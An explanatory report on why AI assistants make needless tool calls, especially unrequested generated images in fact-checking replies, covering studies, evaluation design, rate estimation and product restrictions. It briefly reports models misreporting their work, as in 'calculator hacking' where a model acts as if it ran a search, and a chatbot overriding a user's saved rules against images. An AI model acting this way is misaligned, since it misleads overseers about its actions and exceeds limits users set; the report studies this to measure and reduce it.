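Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard the irrelevance questions are. Ross and colleagues describe many of the tools as largely unrelated to the question, which should make them easy to reject. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes BFCL as always offering a function with a plausible name. In that paper, a model that learned to decline when the right tool was absent did no better on BFCL's irrelevance questions.

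Whether a model makes a needless call depends heavily on how closely the tool resembles the right one. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, tested five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on tools that could accept the details in a request but couldn't do what the user wanted. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only tool checks prices for the Nintendo Switch. The tool needs a game title and a region, and the user has supplied both.

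When the researchers paired requests with tools at random, no model tried to call the useless tool more than 0.16% of the time. When the request contained details the tool could accept, the rate was between 10.5% and 41.9%, depending on the model. Adding up to four more such details raised it to as much as 90.4%.

To check that the match between the tool's inputs and the user's request was causing the wrong calls, the researchers replaced one input with something the user hadn't mentioned, such as whether to include downloadable content. The tool was just as useless, but wrong calls fell by 58% in one model and 83% in another. These were fairly small models, and the main results are for models that didn't reason before answering. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model may call a tool because it can fill in the inputs, without properly taking into account what the tool is for.

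### Need, benefit and the decision to call

A tool can be relevant to a question and still not be worth calling. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a model needs a tool, whether the tool helps, and whether the model calls it. They ran each question with no tool, with a required tool call, and with the model free to choose whether to call one.

Let s_NT be the model's score on a question without the tool and s_AT its score with the tool, both between 0 and 1. The model needs help if s_NT is below an acceptable level. The benefit of the tool, which the researchers call its utility, is

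Δ = s_AT − s_NT.

Under Zeng and colleagues' condition, a call is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. The benefit is at most 1 − s_NT, where s_NT is the model's score without the tool, so a model that already answers perfectly gains nothing from a call.

Suppose a model scores 0.3 when it describes an obscure musician from memory and 0.8 after a web search. The model needed help, and the search raised its score by 0.5. If it scores 0.95 on a famous city from memory but 0.85 after reading unreliable search results, the search was unnecessary and harmful.

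The researchers tested seven models with web search on 500 descriptions of people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model judged how factual the descriptions were. The last column shows the score when the better result for each question is used, whether with or without search.

| Model | No search | Always search | Model chooses | How often it chose to search | Best possible |
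|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Some models searched too much and others too little. Llama-3.2-3B searched every time, while Mistral-3.1-24B never did and lost 0.13 points as a result. GPT-5.5 searched 32% of the time, close to the ideal 39%, but scored no better than it did without search. It seems to have searched on the wrong questions, so a model can have a reasonable overall search rate and still make poor decisions on individual questions.

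The "best possible" scores probably overstate how much a model could gain from better decisions. Scores vary by chance, and picking the higher of two scores raises the average even if search makes no real difference. This is a particular concern for GPT-5.5, because the researchers ran it with random sampling turned on.

The researchers also report GPT-OSS-120B's results by question. Search improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that the model couldn't write well from memory, but worsened 32% of the 150 that it could. Chance probably contributed to both changes, but the second is large enough to suggest that needless searches do some harm.

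The researchers also asked each model whether it knew the answer or needed help, but the replies didn't reliably predict whether the model would search. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes searched after reporting that it didn't need help. This is another reason to be careful with a chatbot's account of its own tool use, such as Grok's explanation that it generated Tal Hagin's image to illustrate scale.

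### Telling models to call less

The simplest remedy for needless tool calls is an instruction. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested several instructions on six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark, When2Tool, gives the model a working tool that fits the task, but the model doesn't need it for easy tasks such as adding 20 and 20, naming the capital of France or predicting what one line of code prints. The hard versions involve numbers in the trillions, facts about invented places and long programs.

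The researchers describe the models' default behavior as "tools are available, therefore use them." With no instruction about when to use tools, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone, about two per task.

They then changed the instruction. The table shows the average change across the six models, compared with no instruction.

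| Instruction | Calls per easy task | Calls per hard task | Accuracy on easy tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools "only if necessary" | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| Tools are "expensive, use sparingly" | −0.55 | −0.35 | −6.3 points | −11.1 points |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.72 | −0.69 | −18.1 points | −41.4 points |

Telling models to use tools only if necessary made almost no difference to how many calls they made. Telling them that tools were expensive did reduce calls, but it also stopped many on hard tasks, where the models needed them. Even a flat ban removed only about 0.7 calls per task, from an average of at least 0.9.

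The first result may have occurred because "only if necessary" relies on the model's existing judgment of what is necessary, which is what needs correcting. A rule based on something in the conversation, such as whether the user has asked for a picture, might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

One experiment tested whether models made better decisions if they first reasoned about whether they needed the tool. This helped some models on easy tasks, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It tended to write that it would call a tool and then never produce a valid call.

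### What internal probes found

A language model represents each token it processes as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers. Sun and colleagues used probes to test whether the hidden states contained information about when a tool was needed, even if the models' behavior didn't reflect it.

The researchers first had each model attempt every task without a tool, and counted the tool as necessary if the model failed. Next they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained a probe on 900 tasks to predict from this hidden state whether the tool was necessary, and tested it on 2,250 others.

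The probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs the tool than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes still scored at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so they weren't just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

The paper's title claims slightly more than this result shows. A probe can show that information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it or could use it unaided. However, the researchers also used the probe to influence the models. When the probe predicted that the tool was unnecessary, they started the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool" and let the model continue. Otherwise, they started it with a sentence saying that a tool was needed.

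This removed 0.66 calls per easy task but only 0.24 per hard task, and overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The instruction to use tools sparingly removed about as many calls overall but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The Llama models only partly followed the opening sentence, so the researchers had to force the format of their replies to get the full effect.

Wu and colleagues got a similar result with search and calculators. Their probes of a model's hidden state predicted whether the model needed help more accurately than most models did when asked. Probes that predicted whether the tool would help were much less accurate, presumably because the hidden state contains little information about what a search will return.

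A model can also show little uncertainty about making a call when none of the tools fits. Malagnino and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern in the hidden state associated with words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable", as opposed to "relevant" and "available". They combined it with two measures of uncertainty to decide which calls to block. On BFCL, this caught 52% of the wrong calls while blocking 5% of the necessary ones. The best comparable method, which used uncertainty alone, caught 37%. With the same patterns, the new method caught 55% of wrong calls on a second benchmark but only 17% on a third, so a signal that works for one set of tools may be much weaker for another.

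### A lean toward calling

In *To Call or Not to Call*, which shares its main title with Wu and colleagues' paper, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated why models call tools too readily. They tested six small models on When2Call. The models called a tool 92% to 99% of the time when a call was right, but asked for a missing required detail only 2% to 42% of the time. In one case, the model called the tool for a Spotify request even though the user hadn't named the song or the device.

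The researchers wanted to know whether the models had stronger internal signals for calling a tool than for not calling one, or whether they leaned toward calling even when those signals were balanced.

1. **Split the hidden state into features.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few active entries in a much longer list. These entries, called features, are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. For Qwen3.5-4B, the hidden state has 2,560 numbers and the list has 20,480 features, of which at most 80 are active at once.
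2. **Sort the replies.** The researchers ran each model on When2Call and had another language model classify the replies. They kept the tool calls and the requests for missing information. For Qwen3.5-4B, there were 2,163 calls and 751 requests.
3. **Choose the features.** They selected one group of features that tended to be more active just before a call, and another that tended to be more active just before a request for information. Five or fewer features were usually enough to predict the decision almost as well as the whole hidden state could.
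4. **Calculate the margin.** The margin *m* is the average activation of the call features minus the average activation of the no-call features. It is positive when the call features are more active.
5. **Fit a curve.** They estimated the probability of a call as P(call) = σ(βm + β₀), using the same function σ as Meta's preference models to turn any number into a probability.

In this formula, β is how strongly the decision depends on the margin, and β₀ is the model's lean when the margin is zero. The model is equally likely to call or not when βm + β₀ = 0, which gives a neutral point of

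m = −β₀/β.

In all six models the neutral point was negative, so the no-call features had to be more active than the call features before a call became less likely than not. If only the balance between the two groups mattered, β₀ and the neutral point would both be zero. For Qwen3.5-4B, β was about 4.0 and the neutral point was about −0.53, which gave it an 89% chance of making a call when the two groups were equally active.

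As an invented example, suppose β = 2 and β₀ = 1, so the neutral point is −0.5. A user asks the assistant to play a song but doesn't name one. The call features have an average activation of 0.9 and the no-call features 1.2, so the margin is −0.3. The evidence favors asking which song the user means, but the probability of a call is still σ(2 × −0.3 + 1) = σ(0.4), or about 60%.

To cancel the lean, we can shift every margin down by 0.5. The margin for the incomplete request becomes −0.8, and the probability of a call falls to σ(−0.6), or about 35%. For a complete request with a margin of 1.5, the shift lowers the probability only from 98% to 95%. In theory, the method could therefore remove many wrong calls and few right ones.

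β₀ is a bias only if equal activation means equal evidence, which isn't guaranteed. If the no-call features tend to have higher activations, the neutral point will be negative even in a model with no preference for calling. The researchers repeated the analysis with different autoencoders and got a negative neutral point in 34 of 36 cases. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one unlucky choice of autoencoder, but a difference in scale could affect most of them in the same way.

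The steering test is better evidence because it changes the model's behavior. While the model was writing, the researchers added a fixed set of numbers to the hidden state at one layer. This weakened the call features and strengthened the no-call features by an amount calculated from the neutral point.

| Model | Correct when a call was needed | Correct when a detail was missing | Change in overall accuracy |
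|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% → 91.8% | 37.8% → 51.1% | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% → 91.7% | 37.6% → 54.6% | +5.1 points |
| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6% → 89.8% | 2.3% → 9.4% | −1.6 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2% → 99.2% | 5.6% → 5.6% | −0.1 points |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7% → 86.7% | 34.7% → 45.9% | +2.3 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0% → 89.9% | 41.7% → 45.8% | +0.8 points |

No-call accuracy rose by 4 to 17 points on five of the six models. On Gemma-3-1B, the loss of correct calls outweighed the gain, and on Gemma-3-4B almost nothing changed. The researchers attribute both results to the models' features, which barely distinguished correct calls from incorrect ones.

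They also tried adding a sentence to the prompt: "When the user's request lacks necessary details, ask before taking action." This instruction raised no-call accuracy by 14 to 54 points, far more than steering did, but it also made every model miss more of the calls it should have made. Ministral-3-8B's accuracy on requests that needed a call fell from 92% to 36%. Steering gave better overall accuracy on four of the six models, and the instruction did better on the two Gemma models.

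Almost any steering away from tool calls should raise no-call accuracy, so the improvement doesn't prove that the researchers correctly measured the models' tendency to call. On a second benchmark, with 100 questions for each of four models, their method raised average overall accuracy from 78% to 83.75%. A simpler steering method, with its strength chosen by trial for each model, reached 82.75%. The calculated strength seems to work well, but there is little evidence that it is the only one that would.

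In this study, the correct response without a tool call was always to ask for missing information, so the results concern the choice between acting and asking. An assistant that is fact-checking a video and already has a search result must instead choose whether to add a picture to its written answer.

### From search to images

None of the studies cited here reports how often models needlessly call an image generator. They tested calls to web search, calculators, code tools and ordinary APIs, mostly using open models and single questions. Public products also have long system prompts, and some models generate images without a tool call.

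There is a little evidence on whether a model that readily uses one tool also readily uses others. Wu and colleagues report how often six open models used web search for their descriptions and a calculator for mathematics problems.

| Model | Chose web search | Chose the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 95% | 56% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0% | 5% |
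| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92% | 94% |

For five of the six models, the two rates are within seven points of each other, although the tools and tasks have little in common. This suggests that the tendency to call tools comes partly from the model, or from the software connecting it to its tools. But Qwen3-30B-IT is a clear exception. Search engines and calculators also both often help people get correct answers, so a model could have learned to use them freely without learning to generate images freely.

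The exact percentages are therefore the results least likely to carry over. The rate at which a given product adds unrequested images to its fact-checks could easily be far lower than the 20% in BFCL, and models differ so much that one product's rate would be a poor guide to another's.

The effect that Liu and colleagues found with the PlayStation request seems more likely to carry over to image generators. These usually take a written prompt, and almost any message can supply one. For example, a post about missiles hitting Tel Aviv at night provides a subject, a place and the lighting. If models call tools partly because they can fill in the inputs, an image generator will nearly always look usable. But the effect grew with the number of inputs the request could fill, and image tools have few, so it might be weaker here.

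The results on instructions should partly apply to images in fact-checks. Telling an assistant to generate images "only if necessary" would probably have little effect. Stronger discouragement stopped useful tool calls along with needless ones, but this matters less for a fact-check than for a mathematics problem, because hardly any user who asks whether a video is real needs a generated picture. Applying the same instruction to every conversation would do more harm, since the assistant might start ignoring requests for pictures.

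The probes may work at least as well for images. To predict whether a model needs a calculator, a probe has to detect the limits of the model's arithmetic. Whether the user has asked for a picture is usually clear from the conversation, so it should be easier to read from the hidden state. Implied requests would be harder. For example, a user who asks what a damaged building looked like before the attack might want either a photograph or a drawing.

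## Measuring how often unrequested images occur

Nobody appears to have published how often fact-checking answers include unrequested images. Tool-calling benchmarks test tools other than image generators. Nie and colleagues reported how Meta's unprompted pictures affected engagement, but not how often users didn't want them. *UEval* (2026) grades the quality of models' answers to questions that call for both text and a picture, so it includes no questions that should be answered without a picture.

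In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 exchanges with Grok on X between August and November 2025 and found that 0.1% of Grok's posts, or about 42, included any media. That count includes requested pictures and existing photos as well as unrequested images. They classified 21.7% of the exchanges, about 9,060, as fact-checking. If all 42 posts were fact-checks with unrequested images, the rate would be just under 0.5%, which serves as a rough ceiling.

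The ceiling may no longer have applied by March 2026, when Grok answered Tal Hagin. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photos, and it posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Users presumably requested nearly all of them, but Grok was clearly producing images far more often than in the autumn, so a rate measured in November 2025 is weak evidence of the rate in March.

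### Two rates

An evaluation needs two measurements:

unrequested-image rate = (verification answers that contain an unrequested image) / (all verification answers given with an image generator available)

missed-request rate = (explicit image requests that the assistant fails to carry out) / (all explicit image requests)

An assistant that never draws scores a perfect 0% on the first and 100% on the second. One that illustrates everything does the reverse.

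An answer with three unrequested images counts once. The denominator should exclude questions that get no answer, which are common on X, where Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to only about 62% of the posts that mentioned it. The missed-request rate should exclude requests that the assistant ought to decline, such as one for a realistic scene of a disputed missile strike, so that sensible refusals don't count as failures.

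When one assistant has a lower unrequested-image rate and another has a lower missed-request rate, we can compare them by weighting each error by the harm it does. Suppose an unrequested image does 20 times as much harm as a missed request, as guessed earlier, and that 1,000 conversations include 200 verification questions and 30 explicit image requests. Assistant A has an unrequested-image rate of 1% and a missed-request rate of 2%, so its expected loss is 20 × 2 + 0.6 = 40.6. Assistant B has rates of 0.1% and 20%, so its expected loss is 20 × 0.2 + 6 = 10. B is better under these assumptions, though people who use an assistant mainly for drawing would prefer A.

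### Building the test set

Real questions make better test items than invented ones because people write very little when they tag a chatbot. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges and found that 79.8% of prompts were replies in existing threads. A question like "Is this true?" can't be understood without the post above it, so each test item has to include the thread and any photo or video.

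There are at least two good sources. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, released 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to October 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026, just before the Iran war. Both have drawbacks:

- **Missing posts.** Migliarini and colleagues released post IDs, not text, so a team has to download the posts again. When Wack and Warren did this in August 2026, 11.5% of the posts that users had questioned were no longer available. Fakes may well be overrepresented among them.
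- **Few photos and videos.** Only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's sample were about whether an image or video was authentic. Their search phrases included "is this true" and "is this correct" but not "is this real", which is what many people would ask about a photo. A test set should deliberately include more of these questions.
- **Insincere questions.** A language model classified 24.4% of Wack and Warren's requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post, and they might enjoy a silly picture. The simplest solution is to report results with and without them, as Wack and Warren did.

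Each real question then gets several variants, most of them based on the reported cases. Each variant has its own comparison, which differs from it in one respect.

| Variant | What the assistant sees | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier image | A previous reply in the thread includes a generated picture | The same reply without the picture |
| Wording | "Can you show whether this is real?" | "Can you tell me whether this is real?" |
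| Missing attachment | The post mentions a video that isn't there | The same post with the video |
| Challenge | After a wrong verdict, the user writes "That's wrong, look again" | After the same wrong verdict, the user asks which sources it used |
| Tool description | "Creates images to illustrate answers" | "Creates images from a written prompt" |
| System prompt | Includes a line encouraging visuals | The same prompt without that line |

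Testing the effect of a user's challenge needs the most care. A conversation with a challenge is longer than the original question and contains an error as well as an objection. If both versions contain the same wrong verdict and a second user message, they differ only in whether that message objects to the verdict.

Explicit image requests serve as controls. Bobek and colleagues list real examples, such as "Ghibli this photo" and "Make this car black". Some controls should come right after a fact-check in the same thread, such as a request for a diagram of how shadows reveal the time of day. An assistant that has learned to avoid images in any conversation that involves fact-checking would pass the other controls but fail these.

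Whether an image is requested depends on what the user wrote before the answer. Annotators can therefore label every conversation before any assistant answers, without knowing which assistants will generate images. They will disagree about some messages, such as "show me what really happened", and these should form a separate group.

The assistant also needs working tools. If it can search today's web, it will find fact-checks that didn't exist when the user asked, so the team should save search results from the time and replay them. The image generator can be a dummy that records the call and ends the run, which saves the cost of producing thousands of pictures. (For models that draw without a tool call, the team has to detect the start of an image in the output instead.)

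### Counting images before judging them

Tool logs record exactly which answers contain an image call. In the test set, annotators' labels show which of those images were unrequested. Live conversations have no such labels, so someone has to judge whether the images were requested, and the measured rate depends heavily on which answers the judge reads.

Suppose a language model judges whether each of 100,000 verification answers contains an unrequested generated image. Its sensitivity, the share of answers with such an image that it flags, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of all other answers that it does not flag, is 99%. Generated images appear in 300 of the answers, and users requested 200 of those, so the true unrequested-image rate is 0.1%.

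| | Judge reads every answer | Judge reads only answers with a generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to judge | 100,000 | 300 |
| Unrequested images flagged | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 999 | 2 |
| Apparent rate | 1.09% | 0.10% |

A judge that reads every answer might mistake a found photo for a generated one, or a written description for a picture. If it does this in just one of every 100 answers, false alarms will outnumber real cases by more than ten to one.

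There is a standard correction for such errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the relation between the true rate θ and the apparent rate p:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With the numbers above, the corrected rate is (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.94, or 0.1%, which is correct. But the team has to estimate the specificity from hand-labelled examples. If its estimate is 99.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate is 0.63%, more than six times too high. If its estimate is 98.5%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 hand-labelled answers, which would remove the need for the judge.

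*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same correction and adds a confidence interval, which would at least reveal the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, that is, when the judge is barely better than guessing. It also considers taking the rate in the hand-labelled answers and adjusting it using the judge's results on the rest. But unrequested images are so rare that a labelled set of 1,000 answers would contain about one example.

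Judges can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring AI agents that handled transactions caught only about 20% of the known kinds of failure. In one part of the data it flagged nothing, and a count of zero can't be corrected into an estimate of the true rate. If a dashboard shows no unrequested images, the judge may be unable to recognize them.

With logs, two people can read all 300 answers, but they won't always agree on which images were unrequested. In Bobek and colleagues' study, two research assistants who sorted prompts into nine purposes had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Deciding whether a user asked for a picture should usually be easier, but implied requests will cause disputes. The team could report a strict rate that counts only images both readers called unrequested, and a broader one that includes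 the disputed images.

### How many trials are enough

An assistant that answers 3,000 verification questions without generating an image could still have a true image-generation rate of about 0.1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no images is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. More generally, zero events in n trials gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of roughly 3/n.

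Even a rate of 0.1% can mean many images. If all 1.8 million mentions of Grok that RTÉ counted on February 28, 2026 had been verification requests that Grok answered, an upper bound of 0.1% would mean up to 1,800 unrequested images that day.

The actual number of verification answers was much lower. If Grok replied to 62% of mentions, as in autumn 2025, it wrote about 1.1 million replies. Estimates of the share that were fact-checks vary:

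| Source | Period in 2025 | Fact-checking share | Unrequested images on February 28 at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?* | February to September | 7.6% | 85 |
| Bobek and colleagues | March to May | 17.8% | 199 |
| Mei and colleagues | August to November | 21.7% | 242 |

The lowest share counts English-language requests and includes a rival bot, Perplexity. All three estimates come from before the war, when people probably had fewer videos to check. So an assistant that produced no unrequested images in a 3,000-question test could still have posted a hundred or more in one day. Most would have had a small audience, since half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. The average was 147, so a few replies reached many more people.

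Comparing two versions of an assistant takes more trials than bounding one. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials in each arm is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Rates to tell apart | Trials per arm | Expected images in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 24 |
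| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

In each case, the team needs to see about 70 images, so it must check more answers when images are rarer.

Testing six variants also makes a false result more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level by six corrects for this, but raises the number of trials needed to distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate to about 7,200 per arm. Six variants, each with its own comparison arm, would therefore require more than 86,000 answers per assistant. A team with less money could run a smaller test first, then retest only the variants that look promising, using new questions.

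Because each variant has a matched comparison, the team can also analyse the results in pairs. Questions that produce an image in both versions, or in neither, provide no evidence of a difference between the versions. Suppose that across 3,000 pairs, 24 questions produce an image only with "show" and nine only with "tell me". If the wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.4% of the time. That would be decent evidence if the team had planned only this comparison, but not if it had tested six.

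Repeating the same questions adds less information than asking new ones, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. If a study asks each question m times and the correlation between answers to the same question is ρ, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 500 questions, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.1, the 5,000 answers are equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones. A few repeats are still useful for finding out whether many questions produce images occasionally or a few produce them constantly.

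Measuring the missed-request rate takes far fewer trials because each request should produce an image. With 400 explicit requests and a true rate of 10%, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

### Test prompts and live traffic

A test set designed to provoke images will overstate how often they occur. Suppose the true rate is 1% for questions about photos and videos and 0.02% for everything else. If photos and videos make up 5% of live questions, the overall rate is

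0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.02% = 0.069%.

A test set in which they make up half would give a rate of 0.51%, more than seven times as high. The team can correct for this by measuring the rate for each kind of question separately and weighting it by that kind's share of live traffic. Variants such as the challenge also need weights, but nobody has published how often users challenge a wrong verdict.

Developers can avoid much of this by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of these replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often the new model will produce that fault after release. OpenAI then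 checks the forecast against the rate in live conversations once the model is released.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the rate of one kind changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right about 92% of such changes, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. It did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

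The simulation's largest error is the most relevant to unrequested images, because it also involved a needless tool call. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools that behaved differently than in the product. They have since fixed one suspected cause, but a forecast of image calls could easily be wrong for the same reason.

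For technical reasons, the simulation also left out conversations with file attachments. Many people who ask ChatGPT whether a photo is real presumably attach the photo, so the method as published would miss the conversations that matter most here.

Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. An exam-style question might make a model answer more formally, with fewer illustrations, though there is no particular reason to think it would hide a habit of drawing pictures.

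Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a publicly available collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat is therefore accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.1%, but not 1% from 0.5%. The Grok threads that Migliarini and colleagues released might work better for a bot that replies in public, because WildChat contains only private conversations.

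Researchers can also sample Grok's posts, which is the only way for outsiders to measure the X bot with its real system prompt. Mei and colleagues collected 500 exchanges a day, sampling each hour in proportion to how much people used Grok. When they checked 48 hours later, 15% of the replies were gone. Replies with images that annoyed someone might be especially likely to disappear, so a team should save replies as soon as they appear.

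However, if 20% of the exchanges are verification answers and 0.1% of those have an unrequested image, a random sample of 500 exchanges a day would contain about one such image every ten days. It is more efficient to collect every reply that has an image and use the random sample only to estimate the number of verification answers. For example, suppose Grok writes five million replies in a week and the sample shows that 20% are verification answers. If the team finds 600 unrequested images among those million answers, the rate is 0.06%.

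The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did work on this scale in January 2026, when it drew 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had made and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 65% of the sample were sexualized, which implied about three million in total. Unrequested images would be harder to count, because researchers would also need the user's earlier messages and, ideally, xAI's logs.

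### Estimating very rare images

Even a large sample can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues calculated that, with about 700,000 conversations, they could reliably detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least one in 35,000, assuming that their audit would detect any fault that appeared ten or more times.

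In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each question produces a given behavior, rather than recording whether it did so in one run. They found that the highest probability in a set of questions grows predictably as the set gets larger. From a small test, they could forecast the worst cases among up to 1,000 times as many questions. The same method could help determine whether a few unusual threads make an assistant almost certain to generate an image, even if the average rate is tiny. Their examples were dangerous chemistry and power-seeking, so someone would first have to check that image generation follows the same pattern.

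Another approach makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and give each answer a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For images, the estimate would be

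rate = (sum of the weights of answers with an unrequested image) / (number of answers sampled).

Suppose the altered model adds an unrequested image to 20% of 10,000 answers, and the average weight of those 2,000 answers is 0.005. The estimated rate for the original model is 2,000 × 0.005 / 10,000, or 0.1%. Sampling 10,000 answers from the original model would have produced about ten images instead of 2,000. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few answers have very large weights, which can happen when the altered model adds images in different situations from the original. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer could use it for Grok or ChatGPT.

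## Restricting the image tool in deployed products

A developer who finds unrequested images in live answers can restrict the image tool much faster than they can retrain the model. The easiest change is to instruct the model to use the tool sparingly, but in tests with other tools, such instructions either did little or also stopped useful calls. Restrictions in the software around the model are more reliable.

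### Leaving the tool out

The strongest restriction is a verification mode with no image generator. When a user asks whether a video is real, the product gives the model a list of tools that includes web search but not image generation. The product also omits the image tool's description from the context, so the description can't prompt the model to generate an image. If the model writes an image call anyway, the surrounding software can't run it.

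OpenAI and Google also recommend limiting the number of tools. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* warns that too many tools can make a model pick the wrong one, and suggests choosing tools to suit the conversation.

Some users want to be able to turn image generation off themselves. In *Allow the disabling of Image Generation in Chat*, a customer of the AI company Venice asks for a switch that does this. The customer had saved rules against images in the chatbot's memory, but the chatbot kept illustrating narrative prompts and using up the customer's image allowance.

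Leaving the tool out also prevents helpful images, such as a diagram of how shadows show the time of day. It does nothing if the product fails to recognize a verification request or the model has another way to make a picture.

### Settings that forbid some tools

Developers can also keep the image tool on the list but forbid the model to use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have settings for this.

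| Company | To forbid every tool | To allow search but not images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Set tool choice to "none" | List the allowed tools, in "auto" mode |
| Anthropic | Set tool choice to "none" | Leave the image tool out of the request |
| Google | Set the mode to "NONE" | List the allowed functions, in "VALIDATED" mode |

An example in *Class ToolChoiceAllowed*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, includes image generation in a list of allowed tools, so a developer can block image generation by leaving it off the list. Anthropic's *Define tools*, written when Claude Opus 4.8 was the latest Opus model, lists four options for tool choice, none of which lets a developer allow only some of the tools.

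Besides listing the allowed tools, a developer needs to choose a mode that lets the model answer without calling one. OpenAI's "required" mode and Google's "ANY" mode force the model to call a tool every time, so an assistant that had finished searching could not write its verdict. Google's newer Interactions API also accepts a list of allowed tools, but its example uses the "any" mode, which is unsuitable for a fact-checking bot.

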